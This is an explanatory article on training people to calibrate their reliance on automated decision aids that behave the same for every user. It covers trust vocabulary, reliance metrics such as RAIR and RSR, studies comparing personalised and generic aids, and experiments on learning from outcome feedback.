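# Training people to rely appropriately on automated systems that are the same for every user

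## Trust, reliance and systems that treat every user alike

Training for appropriate reliance uses instruction, practice and feedback to teach people when to follow an automated system and when to overrule it. These systems range from the protections in an airliner's cockpit to software that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor. Many are generic, meaning they behave the same way for every user, whereas a personalised system changes its advice, its timing or the force it applies according to data about the individual user. Because a generic system does not adjust to individuals, each user must learn where that particular system is worth following and where it is not.

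Suppose a travel website has a program that labels hotel reviews as genuine or fake, and two moderators who see the same labels and make the final decision on each review. Moderator A has done the job for years and catches a fair number of fakes unaided. Moderator B started last week and does no better than chance. When the program labels a review as fake, the sensible response may differ between them, because a label that is more accurate than B's guess could easily be less accurate than A's judgement.

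### The vocabulary of trust and reliance

Most of the terms predate machine-learned advice and come from studies of cockpits, ships and process plants. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished four ways people relate to automation. Use means that an operator voluntarily turns automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is neglect of it. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people left operating the system.

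Disuse commonly starts with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to designers who forget how rare the event they want to detect is. For example, if an alarm catches 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in only 1% of normal moments, and a fault is present in one moment out of a thousand, the crew will hear about ten false alarms for every true one. It is not unreasonable for people to stop reacting to such an alarm, but they will then miss the true ones too.

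*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) is the usual source for the definition of trust. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the observable act of following the system or leaving work to it. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording what people do.

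Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a sequence they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the automation shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust shapes the intention to rely on the automation, and that intention becomes reliance if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also affect reliance. People can also rely on advice from a source they do not trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available.

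Reliance is appropriate when a person follows the system in the cases where it does better than they would alone, and only in those cases. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. These definitions can conflict. Someone who sensibly follows an aid that is right 95% of the time will over-rely on it in one case out of twenty, because they can't tell beforehand which case that will be. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by separating random errors from systematic ones. If the aid's errors have no pattern that a person could detect, the best policy is always to follow an aid that does better than the person on average, and never to follow one that does worse. A trainer can teach users to distinguish the aid's correct advice from its errors only where the errors have such a pattern.

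Experimenters often apply the stricter, case-by-case standard, under which people should accept every correct recommendation and reject every incorrect one. The related term "appropriate trust" is also unsettled. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed work from 2012 to mid-2022 and found no single definition.

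According to Parasuraman and Riley, misuse can lead to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. The first is called complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. The second is called automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. The resulting mistakes are either omission errors or commission errors. In an omission error, a person misses an event because the system did not report it. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer unaided but misses it after incorrect advice.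 As an example of disuse, Lee and See mention paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

The last group of terms describes how well trust fits the system. Trust calibration is the match between a user's trust and what the system can do. The idea goes back to the psychologist Bonnie Muir. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) recounts that she wrote in 1987 that human supervisors have to learn to match their trust to the machine's trustworthiness and then use the machine accordingly. Lee and See add resolution and specificity. A user's trust has poor resolution if large differences in the system's capability produce only small differences in trust, such as a rating of 8 out of 10 for a function that nearly always works and 7 for one that fails every third time. Functional specificity is the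 degree to which trust attaches to particular functions or modes instead of the whole system, and temporal specificity is the degree to which trust changes with the system's capability from moment to moment. Trust can be well calibrated on average but wrong for every function if the user trusts the good functions too little and the bad ones too much.

### Tailoring the system or tailoring the training

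An aid that adapts to each user presents several difficulties. It needs data about the individual, and there are none on a new user's first day. The adaptive interfaces that *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) mentions use computational models to predict how people will interact with an AI system, but there is little to base a model of a particular person on until that person has left some record of behaviour. If equipment is shared, the system also needs to know who is using it. A record of someone's errors at work is sensitive, and the person may not want an employer or a manufacturer to hold it. Certification is harder too, because a tester can examine what every user will meet by checking one fixed behaviour, but an aid that varies with its user has many behaviours to check. The importance of these difficulties will differ between a cockpit, a clinic and a website, and none of them rules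 out personalisation everywhere.

They apply to the system, however, and not in the same way to the teaching. In one design from *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the aid tailors its output by adding an explanation supporting its recommendation when the user's trust is low. The hypothesis is that this will reduce under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance, and will work better than explaining every recommendation to every user. So two people with different levels of trust would receive different output on the same case.

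Training can be tailored to each person without changing the system's output. An instructor can show moderator A reviews that A judged correctly and the program got wrong, show moderator B reviews that the program judged correctly and B got wrong, and then send both back to the same unaltered program. The instructor needs data about A and B, but an hour of practice can supply it, and none of it has to go into the software. Conversely, a system that adapts to each user can come with one standard leaflet for everybody.

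### One program, two moderators

Suppose half of the reviews are type X, long and detailed, and the program is right on 95% of them. The other half are type Y, short and bland, and the program is right on 60% of them. Working alone, Moderator A is right 70% of the time on both types, and Moderator B is right 50% of the time on both. These numbers are invented but not far-fetched. Schemmer and colleagues used hotel reviews in an experiment and report that people on average do only slightly better than chance at judging them.

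If moderators A and B always follow the program, each gets the program's own accuracy of 77.5%, the average of 95% and 60%. If they follow it only on type X and decide for themselves on type Y, A gets 82.5%, the average of 95% and 70%, and B gets 72.5%, the average of 95% and 50%.

| Rule | Moderator A | Moderator B |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 70% | 50% |
| Always follow the program | 77.5% | 77.5% |
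| Follow it on type X only | 82.5% | 72.5% |

So the advice "be careful with short reviews" raises A's accuracy by five points and lowers B's by five. No rule in the table is best for both, and their average accuracy is 77.5% whether both always follow the aid or both follow it only on type X. If each moderator uses the rule that fits, the average rises to 80%. An aid that hid its label on short reviews from A but showed it to B would get the same result without A having to learn anything. How much real personalised systems gain would have to be measured.

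The table applies a simple rule that a person should follow the aid on the types of case where its accuracy exceeds their own. On short reviews, the program is 60% accurate, so Moderator A, who is 70% accurate, should not follow it, while B, who is 50% accurate, should. Each moderator needs to know both the program's accuracy and their own. A published accuracy figure of 77.5% would mislead A, who would compare it with 70% and follow the program everywhere. With separate figures of 95% for long reviews and 60% for short ones, both moderators would still need to know their own accuracy, and people often misjudge their own skill. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explainable AI in decision support, also ties appropriate reliance to the person's accuracy relative to the automation's.

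The threshold also moves. If B improves with practice and passes 60% on short reviews, the rule that was right for B in the first week becomes wrong, even though the program has not changed.

Both rules work by type of case, and within a type they treat the program's errors as random. Cancro and colleagues point out the weakness in this. Knowing that a system scored 99% in testing does not help anyone decide whether the case on the screen is the one in a hundred that it gets wrong. A person who could tell which side was right at each disagreement would do far better than the results in the table. If the moderators' errors are independent of the program's, A would reach about 93% and B about 89%, since they would then fail only where person and program are both wrong. These figures show how much better it would be to judge each disagreement correctly than to sort cases into two types. Nobody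 should expect training to achieve that, but most of the methods that trainers have tried aim for something in between.

### Two ratios for measuring reliance

To find out whether people discriminate between right and wrong advice, an experimenter has to know what they would have done without it. A final answer that matches the advice may mean that the advice persuaded the person, or that the person already thought the same. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer each case alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In four of them the advice agrees with the first answer, so the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgement. Schemmer and colleagues set these four aside and calculate two ratios from the rest.

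Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers that the person changed to match right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers that the person kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1. A person who always follows the aid has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a person who never follows it has the reverse. A person who followed the aid whenever it was right and never when it was wrong would score 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical goal, since nobody can detect random errors.

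An older scoring method counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. This makes a considerable difference for a weak user such as B. The program in the example gives 22.5 wrong labels per hundred reviews, so if B always follows it, the older method counts 22.5 cases of over-reliance. But B would have got half of those reviews wrong without the program. The advice did harm only in the other 11.25, and these are the cases that enter RSR.

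Even together, the two ratios are not enough to tell whether someone relies well on the program. Suppose again that the errors are independent, and that both moderators follow the program on type X only. Both then have a RAIR of 0.61 and an RSR of 0.89, yet A does five points better than by always following the program, and B does five points worse. The results differ because the two kinds of disagreement occur at different rates. Per hundred reviews, A's first answer is wrong and the advice right in 23.25 cases, and the reverse is true in 15.75. For B the counts are 38.75 and 11.25. Because B is wrong more often, B is more likely to reject a good correction when not following the advice.

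Schemmer and colleagues put this into an inequality. The person adds something to the aid's own performance if

RSR × (right first answers that met wrong advice) > (1 − RAIR) × (wrong first answers that met right advice)

The left side is the aid's errors that the person catches, and the right side is the good advice that the person wastes. These are 14 and 9 for A, and 10 and 15 for B, which gives the differences in the table, plus five and minus five. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if person and aid together outperform both the person alone and the aid alone. B does best by following the program everywhere, and ought to do so, but can never pass this demanding test with the rules in the table. Schemmer and colleagues also say that one should favour the AI's advice in a case like B's.

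In their own experiment, they gave 199 people recruited online 16 hotel reviews each to classify as genuine or deceptive, with advice from a classifier. The classifier was right on 86% of reviews overall, but they chose the reviews so that its advice was right in exactly half of the cases. One group saw only the recommendation, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the classifier. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). RSR changed little, from 71.9% to 69.5%. People in both groups mostly stuck to their first answers and rejected more good advice than they accepted. Neither group did significantly better with the classifier's advice than without it.

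Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the two-step procedure: someone who has just committed to an answer may cling to it, which could explain part of the low RAIR. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer to study people who see the case and the advice together, because many real decisions include no separate unaided judgement. That describes work fairly, but without a first answer, or some estimate of it, an experimenter cannot tell a moderator whom the program persuaded from one who already agreed. Most researchers have accepted the artificiality of asking for one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used a two-step or multi-step procedure. The participants were lay people or crowd workers in 20 of the 22,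 so most of this evidence comes from people like B and not from people like A.

### Why more trust, or more agreement, proves little

Even if an aid is good, a training course that raises trainees' trust in it, or the share of its recommendations that they accept, may not be a success.

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants who reported more trust in the classifier had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning that they took more of both the good advice and the bad. The effects were small, and because participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, it is hard to tell whether trust led to reliance or followed from it. Still, we would expect this pattern if trust acts as a general readiness to follow the aid's recommendations, whether they are good or bad.

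Trust scores also predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation. In a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, described by Mehrotra and colleagues, users received information about an expert system. This helped them judge its reliability more accurately but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, so a trainer who tested them with a questionnaire would have reported a success.

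Agreement has the same flaw, even though it measures behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a person who makes ten yes-or-no decisions with an AI system that is right on seven of them, and who follows seven of its ten recommendations. The 70% follow rate matches the system's accuracy, but it doesn't show that the person's reliance is well calibrated, because the results depend on which seven recommendations they follow. If they follow the seven correct ones and overrule the three errors, all ten decisions are right. If they follow all three errors and four of the correct recommendations, only four decisions are right. If they pick the seven at random, the expected score is 5.8 out of ten, which is lower than the seven they would get by following every recommendation.

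Moderator A can make the same mistake on a larger scale. A's best rule is to hand the program the long reviews, which make up half of the total. If A handed over a random half instead, the follow rate would be the same, but accuracy would fall from 82.5% to 73.75%. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, base their formal account on this distinction between how often people follow a recommendation and when they follow it. They treat reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and calculate the loss from following too often or too seldom separately from the loss from failing to tell the cases apart. The two losses call for different training. Someone who follows too seldom needs to learn that the aid is better than they think, but that lesson wouldn't help someone who follows the right amount in the wrong cases.

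Schoeffer and colleagues stress that a rise in accuracy does not prove that people have learned to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Suppose a person makes ten yes-or-no decisions with a system that is right 70% of the time. If they follow eight recommendations at random instead of seven, their expected score rises from 5.8 to 6.2. On such decisions, following any aid more often raises expected accuracy in this way, as long as the aid is right more often than not.

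Experiments on explanations show this problem in practice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation at all. The sizes of these effects are very uncertain, with confidence intervals from 0.3% to 32.9% for the rise and from 1.0% to 24.6% for the fall. An experimenter who measured only the uptake of good advice would have recommended the examples. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in plain language raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect on people's adherence was not measurably different for right and wrong advice, and they corrected wrong advice about as often without explanations (40.0%)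 as with them (37.7%). The paper warns against reading the gain as a better ability to tell correct advice from incorrect.

Training can go wrong in the same way, in either direction. A lecture on the dangers of automation might make trainees wary of everything the aid recommends, which would raise their RSR and lower their RAIR. The lecture would appear effective in a study that measured only over-reliance. Trainees cannot be checked against a correct rate of acceptance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on one, and so judge reliance by whether the advice was correct and, more recently, also by whether the user's own decision was correct. Evidence that a course works would be a rise in one ratio with no matching fall in the other, or a clear net gain after weighting each kind of disagreement appropriately for each user.

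All of this requires a known right answer. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers have applied the idea of calibrated trust to decisions that have no right answer. Their example is a hiker who asks a program for the shorter of two paths, gets a correct answer, follows it, and is hurt in a storm on a stretch without shelter. By the usual measure the hiker relied on the program appropriately, because its advice was correct, but nobody considered whether the shorter path was the right thing to ask about. The objection is strong for open-ended choices and much weaker for judging whether a review is fake. Even then, someone has to know which reviews are fake. Schemmer and colleagues could score their participants because crowd workers had written the deceptive reviews to order. A moderator on a live website may go for months without finding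 out which reviews were genuine.

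## What is lost when assistance does not adapt to the user

In the two-moderator example, a program that adapted its labels to each person would gain 2.5 percentage points over the best single rule. For a real aid, the corresponding figure is a rough estimate of how much training could recover. A few researchers have built aids that adapt to the user and compared them with generic ones, on logic puzzles, exercise plans and a surgical robot. The adaptive aids often helped, but most of the gain seems to have come from something other than tailoring them to the user.

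### Correct advice that leaves a user worse off

A generic aid can do harm even if all its suggestions are correct. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show this with a task of at most two choices. Going left at the start ends the task and earns 0.5 points. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 point and left loses 1. The best plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced user goes left at the start, and would choose at random if they reached the second choice.

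Now suppose an assistant always suggests the best action. The user accepts each suggestion with probability α, and otherwise does what they would have done alone. Their expected score is

(1 − α)/2 + α²

The first term covers the times when the user ignores the first suggestion and takes the half point. The second covers the times when they accept it. The second choice is then worth α on average, because accepting again earns 1 and choosing at random earns 0 on average. The total exceeds 0.5 only if α is above 0.5. A user who accepts a quarter of the suggestions averages 0.44, less than they would get with no help, because they sometimes follow the first suggestion into the risky branch and then ignore the second. A user who accepts three quarters averages 0.69.

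An assistant that accounted for α would suggest left to the reluctant user, who would then keep the 0.5 points. Adapting the advice therefore prevents a loss of 0.06 points for this user. Teaching them to accept three suggestions in four would gain 0.25 points without changing the assistant.

In practice, α has to be estimated from the user's behaviour, which Dieckow and Murena do with Bayes' rule. Suppose that α is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and that the user, left alone, would be equally likely to choose either of two options. If the user chooses the option the assistant suggested, the probability that α is 0.8 rises from 50% to 60%. If the user chooses the other option, it falls to 20%. Agreement is weaker evidence than refusal because the user might have made the same choice without the suggestion.

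Dieckow and Murena tested the method only on simulated users crossing a grid. With users who accepted at most 30% of suggestions, the assistant that estimated the user's parameters scored as well as one given the true parameters, and clearly better than one that always suggested the best move. Estimation errors hurt performance most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its suggestions.

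### Estimating how far a person over-relies

It is harder to estimate how often someone follows wrong advice, because outside an experiment nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, address this with probe questions, for which the experimenters know the right answer and have the aid recommend a wrong one.

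Their participants, recruited online, played doctors prescribing medicines to aliens. Each prescription was a logic puzzle, and participants had 20 minutes to solve as many as possible. The aid recommended the best medicine on about 60% of puzzles, a second-best one on 20% and a wrong one on 20%. The best answer scored 1 point and the second-best 0.5, so the aid's recommendations would average 0.7 points.

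In a first experiment with 147 people, Swaroop and colleagues ranked participants by how often they gave the aid's answer when it was not the best one, and called the upper half over-reliers. Two probe questions, which people had finished after about six minutes, were enough to classify 92% of them correctly. Adding response times and personality scores did not improve the prediction. Easy puzzles made better probes than hard ones, presumably because almost anyone may rely on the aid when a puzzle is hard. The 92% is probably slightly too high, because the ranking was based on the first half of the session, which included the probes.

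Swaroop and colleagues used data from an earlier study to work out when over-reliers and other users each did best with no advice, with advice before their first answer, or with advice after it. They then planned to give over-reliers advice before their first answer when the aid was certain, and no advice when it was uncertain. The others would get advice on every puzzle, after their first answer if the puzzle was easy and the aid certain, and before it otherwise.

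A second experiment, with 526 people, compared this personalised system with three alternatives. One swapped the two groups' rules, one gave everybody advice first on every puzzle, and one chose the form of help at random. The table shows people's average score minus the aid's own score, in hundredths of a point, with standard errors of 1 or 2.

| Rule for giving advice | Over-reliers | Others |
|---|---|---|
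| Rule designed for over-reliers | +3 | +8 |
| Rule designed for the others | −3 | +5 |
| Advice first on every puzzle | −3 | +9 |
| Random mix | −10 | +9 |

Over-reliers did 0.06 better with their own rule than with advice first on every puzzle (p = 0.006). Among the others, the differences between rules were not significant. Over the whole sample, people with the personalised system and people who always got advice first both averaged 4 above the aid.

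Judging by the top row of the table, a generic system that hid uncertain advice from everybody would have matched the personalised one, without probe questions. The rule of hiding uncertain advice was designed for over-reliers, but it served the other participants about as well as any. They also spent less time on each puzzle with it (40 seconds, against 51 with the rule meant for them) and rated the aid as more helpful. Swaroop and colleagues did not present the generic system as a separate condition, but they randomly assigned people in both groups to that rule, so the comparison seems fair.

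### Knowing the user, or knowing when the aid is wrong

Hiding uncertain advice worked so well partly because the experimenters counted the aid as uncertain exactly when its advice was wrong. No real aid has that information. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), a larger Harvard study, makes the same simplification. It chooses the form of help using reinforcement learning, a family of methods for finding which action earns the most reward in each situation.

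Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. On each question, the system could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. Which option it offered depended on five facts. Two were which of four concepts the question involved and whether the system's advice was right. The other three were the participant's accuracy so far on that concept, score on three opening questions, and need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys thinking. All the facts except the concept had two possible values, which makes 64 situations.

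Buçinca and colleagues first recorded 142 people making 24 decisions each while the form of help varied more or less at random. If the goal is accuracy on the current question, the learning method then amounts to choosing the form of help with which people were most often right in each situation. The data are thin for this purpose, because about 3,400 decisions spread over 256 combinations of situation and help give an average of only 13 per combination.

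They tested the resulting policies on new participants, 316 in one experiment and 964 in another. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), describes the first experiment. Each person answered 21 questions with a simulated aid that was right on 15 of them, and a comparison group saw a recommendation and an explanation for every question. People with the accuracy policy made significantly more correct decisions than the comparison group, whether their need for cognition was high or low. In the larger experiment, people with the accuracy policy also did better than those who got only explanations and those who got help at random. Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences reports that in many cases the person and aid together outperformed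 either alone, and presents the study as an argument for aids that adapt to individual users.

The results support that case less than they appear to. The accuracy policy tended to withhold help where the advice was wrong and show the full recommendation where it was right, both for people high in need for cognition and for people low in it. The mix of help it chose did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.10). If a system showed only the 15 correct recommendations, a participant who accepted all of them and guessed on the other six questions would on average get 18 out of 21 right, or 86%, compared with 71% for the aid alone. The system would need no data about the participant. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that using the true answer in this way is unrealistic. None of their comparison groups had an aid that withheld wrong advice from everyone, so it is hard to say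 how much the information about each person added.

Individual differences were clearer when the policy's goal was learning, measured by later questions that people answered without help. With that goal, the method chose explanations alone and help on request more often for people low in need for cognition than for people high in it (p = 0.002). However, the learning policy produced significantly more learning than the accuracy policy only among people low in need for cognition, and only in the smaller experiment.

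Buçinca and colleagues also found that people low in need for cognition rarely pressed the button for help, while those high in it were more than twice as likely to. This matters for generic systems too, because some users will never see what an optional feature offers, even though it is the same for everyone.

With a real aid, whose confidence only roughly indicates whether it is right, knowing the person could matter more than in these experiments. Hiding every doubtful recommendation would also hide some correct ones, which weak users need more than strong users do. This was moderator B's position on short reviews. In these two studies, perfect knowledge of the aid's errors removes that trade-off, so they may well understate what personalisation could add.

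### A personal setting for a delayed robot

Jiang and Chua (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation*, did compare personal help directly with a generic version of the same help. Telemanipulation means controlling a remote device by hand. If the picture arrives late, people tend to overshoot the target. A common remedy is to scale the movement down, so that the robot moves less for a given movement of the hand. Jiang and Chua calculated the scaling factor, called the gain, as

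gain = average peak reach without delay ÷ average peak reach with delay

For example, someone who reaches 25 mm without delay and 30 mm with it would get a gain of 0.83. Jiang and Chua measured this in a simulator for each of 20 participants, separately for every combination of three delays, three distances and three directions. They averaged across participants to get the generic gain. On another day, the participants moved rings between pegs with a real surgical robot, once without scaling, once with the generic gain and once with their own.

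Scaling made movements smoother and straighter and improved a combined score of error and time. It did not improve final accuracy, and made it worse at a delay of 250 ms. Across the group, the personal gain had no consistent advantage over the generic one, but it led to smaller early reaching errors for movements towards the body and a better combined score at a delay of 400 ms. Participants also reported a slightly lower workload with the personal gain, by 3.5 points on a scale from 0 to 120.

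For most participants, the gain they needed fell in a similar way as the delay grew, which may be why the average suited them. The personal gains may also have lost some precision on the real robot, because they came from a simulator with a simpler view of the task. With 20 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest average advantage for personal gains. People also adapt to fixed physical assistance, so a generic gain that fits someone poorly at first may serve them better with practice.

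### When adapting to the user pays

A simple model helps to explain results like Jiang and Chua's. Suppose that a person's error grows with the square of the difference between the gain they get and the gain that would suit them best. The average error added by a generic gain is then proportional to the variance of people's best gains. The average error added by personal gains is proportional to the variance of the mistakes made in estimating those best gains. Personalisation therefore reduces error only if people's best gains vary more than the estimation mistakes do. Good estimates take time. Jiang and Chua's procedure required 135 delayed reaches from each participant, plus at least 56 without delay.

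When an aid gives advice, differences between users matter only if they change which help is best. Two moderators who are 65% and 75% accurate on short reviews should both overrule an aid that is 60% accurate on them, so neither loses anything if the aid is generic. More is lost when some users are better than the aid and others worse on the same cases, or when many users over-rely on the aid and it gives no usable sign of when it is likely to be wrong. Otherwise, making a generic aid withhold or flag its doubtful advice looks like a better first step than modelling its users.

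Modelling users has drawbacks too. Probe questions require deliberately wrong advice, which nobody should give about a real patient, and Swaroop and colleagues point out that doctors would know if a patient was fake. The researchers also expect a person's over-reliance to vary with the task and perhaps with the day, so the system would have to keep measuring it.

A less obvious cost is that the help changes while the user is still learning how to use it. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, everyone worked with a random mix of help for ten minutes before the rules changed. Afterwards, the people who were not over-reliers followed wrong advice 22% of the time, whichever rule they had moved to, apparently because they had learned to check it. In the second experiment, the personalised rule took over after about six minutes, and people who were not over-reliers then followed wrong advice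 41% of the time, compared with 18% for those who kept the random mix. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating. If it is confirmed, the system identified people who used advice carefully and then changed the help before the habit was established, which made some of them less careful.

Trainers would face the same difficulty with a program that adapts. The instruction "Check the label on short reviews" is useful only if the program keeps treating short reviews the same way. A moderator can study a fixed program's errors for as long as it takes and tell the next moderator where they occur.

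## Learning from right-and-wrong feedback how far to trust a fixed system

A fixed program's past results are good evidence of how it will perform in the future. Outcome feedback gives users this evidence by telling them the right answer after each case they decide with the program's help, so they can adjust how much they rely on it. In principle, moderators A and B could learn both numbers they need this way, the program's accuracy on each type of review and their own, but it is less certain that people manage this in practice.

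### What an AI system's confidence is worth

Many aids display a confidence score beside each recommendation, and the scores are often systematically too high or too low. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this. They gave 200 people recruited online 50 trials each, in a session that typically took about nine minutes. On each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI system's answer to which of two colours had more dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the answer was correct and immediately found out whether their judgement was right. Both colours had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the confidence score related to whether the answer was marked correct.

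Each participant saw one of four patterns, which stayed the same for all 50 trials. In every pattern, the AI was right half the time, and its scores for right and wrong answers differed enough that a perfect observer could have correctly judged 97% of the answers as right or wrong.

| Pattern | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
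|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People got better at judging which answers to accept, rather than just trusting the AI more or less overall. Those who used the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten, when they accepted 92% of its right answers.

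With the reversed pattern, people started below chance because they took high confidence as a good sign. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or lower. In the reversed pattern, 44% were non-learners, compared with less than 15% in the other three patterns.

### How one wrong answer changes trust

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model of what a person believes and how each outcome changes it. The person converts the AI's stated confidence, c, into the accuracy they expect from it, v:

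log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

The logarithms are natural. Baseline trust, b, determines the accuracy the person expects when the AI reports 50% confidence. Sensitivity, w, is how strongly the person's expectation follows the confidence score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 expects the AI's accuracy to match its reported confidence, while someone with a negative w expects the AI to be wrong more often when it reports higher confidence.

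After each trial the person compares this expectation with the outcome, g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference, g − v, is the prediction error, and it changes both numbers:

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + α × (g − v) × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. Li and Steyvers estimated four rates for each person, because b and w may change at different speeds, and the speed of each may differ after right and wrong answers. The formula is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from research on Pavlovian conditioning.

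On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they expected the AI to be right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence. Suppose such a person has a learning rate of 0.18 for both numbers and sees an answer the AI gives with 80% confidence. The logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 is 1.39, so the right side of the first equation is 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.39 = 1.56, which corresponds to an expected accuracy of 0.83. If the answer is wrong, the prediction error is −0.83, so b falls from 0.60 to 0.45 and w from 0.69 to 0.48. The next time the AI reports 80% confidence, the person expects an accuracy of 0.75.

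A right answer would have raised the expectation only from 0.83 to 0.84, because the person already expected one. The wrong answer also raises the accuracy the person expects at a stated confidence of 20%, from 0.41 to 0.45, because the score has just proved misleading and the person now gives less weight to both high and low scores.

Judging by the fitted values, the average participant began by expecting the AI to be right more often than not whenever its confidence was above about 30%. By the end, at trial 50, people with the overconfident AI had raised this cut-off to about 66%, not far from the best value of 75%. People with the underconfident AI still had a cut-off of about 29%, close to their best value of 25%. They gained mainly by applying it more consistently, as their sensitivity had risen several-fold. Sensitivity had also risen several-fold for people with the standard and overconfident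 patterns.

With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed at a faster rate after wrong answers (0.46) than after right ones (0.29). With the underconfident AI, it changed faster after right answers (0.51) than after wrong ones (0.14). Li and Steyvers take this to mean that people learn most from the outcomes that reveal most about the particular AI.

In the reversed pattern, learners finished with a sensitivity of −2.15 and non-learners with 0.01. The non-learners had stopped believing the score but hadn't learned to use it in reverse. After wrong answers, their learning rate for sensitivity was 0.015, compared with 0.50 for learners. This difference largely restates that one group learned and the other didn't, so a trainer can't use it to predict who will struggle. One sentence of instruction would presumably have helped the non-learners more than another 50 trials.

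Several features of the experiment made learning easier. Feedback was immediate and always correct, and the confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Because the AI was wrong half the time, participants saw about 25 errors each, whereas a moderator who handles 50 long reviews, on which the program is 95% accurate, will see only two or three errors. The dots also gave participants no usable evidence of their own. They learned when the AI was likely to be right, but never had to compare that with their own chance of being right, as A and B must on every review.

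### Do people and aids do better together when there is feedback?

That comparison needs experiments that measured the person alone, the aid alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 such experiments, from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They supplied 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, the difference in performance in standard deviations. People with an AI system did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

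When people were better than the AI, the combination of the two beat either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that kept the interface and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. On pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average.

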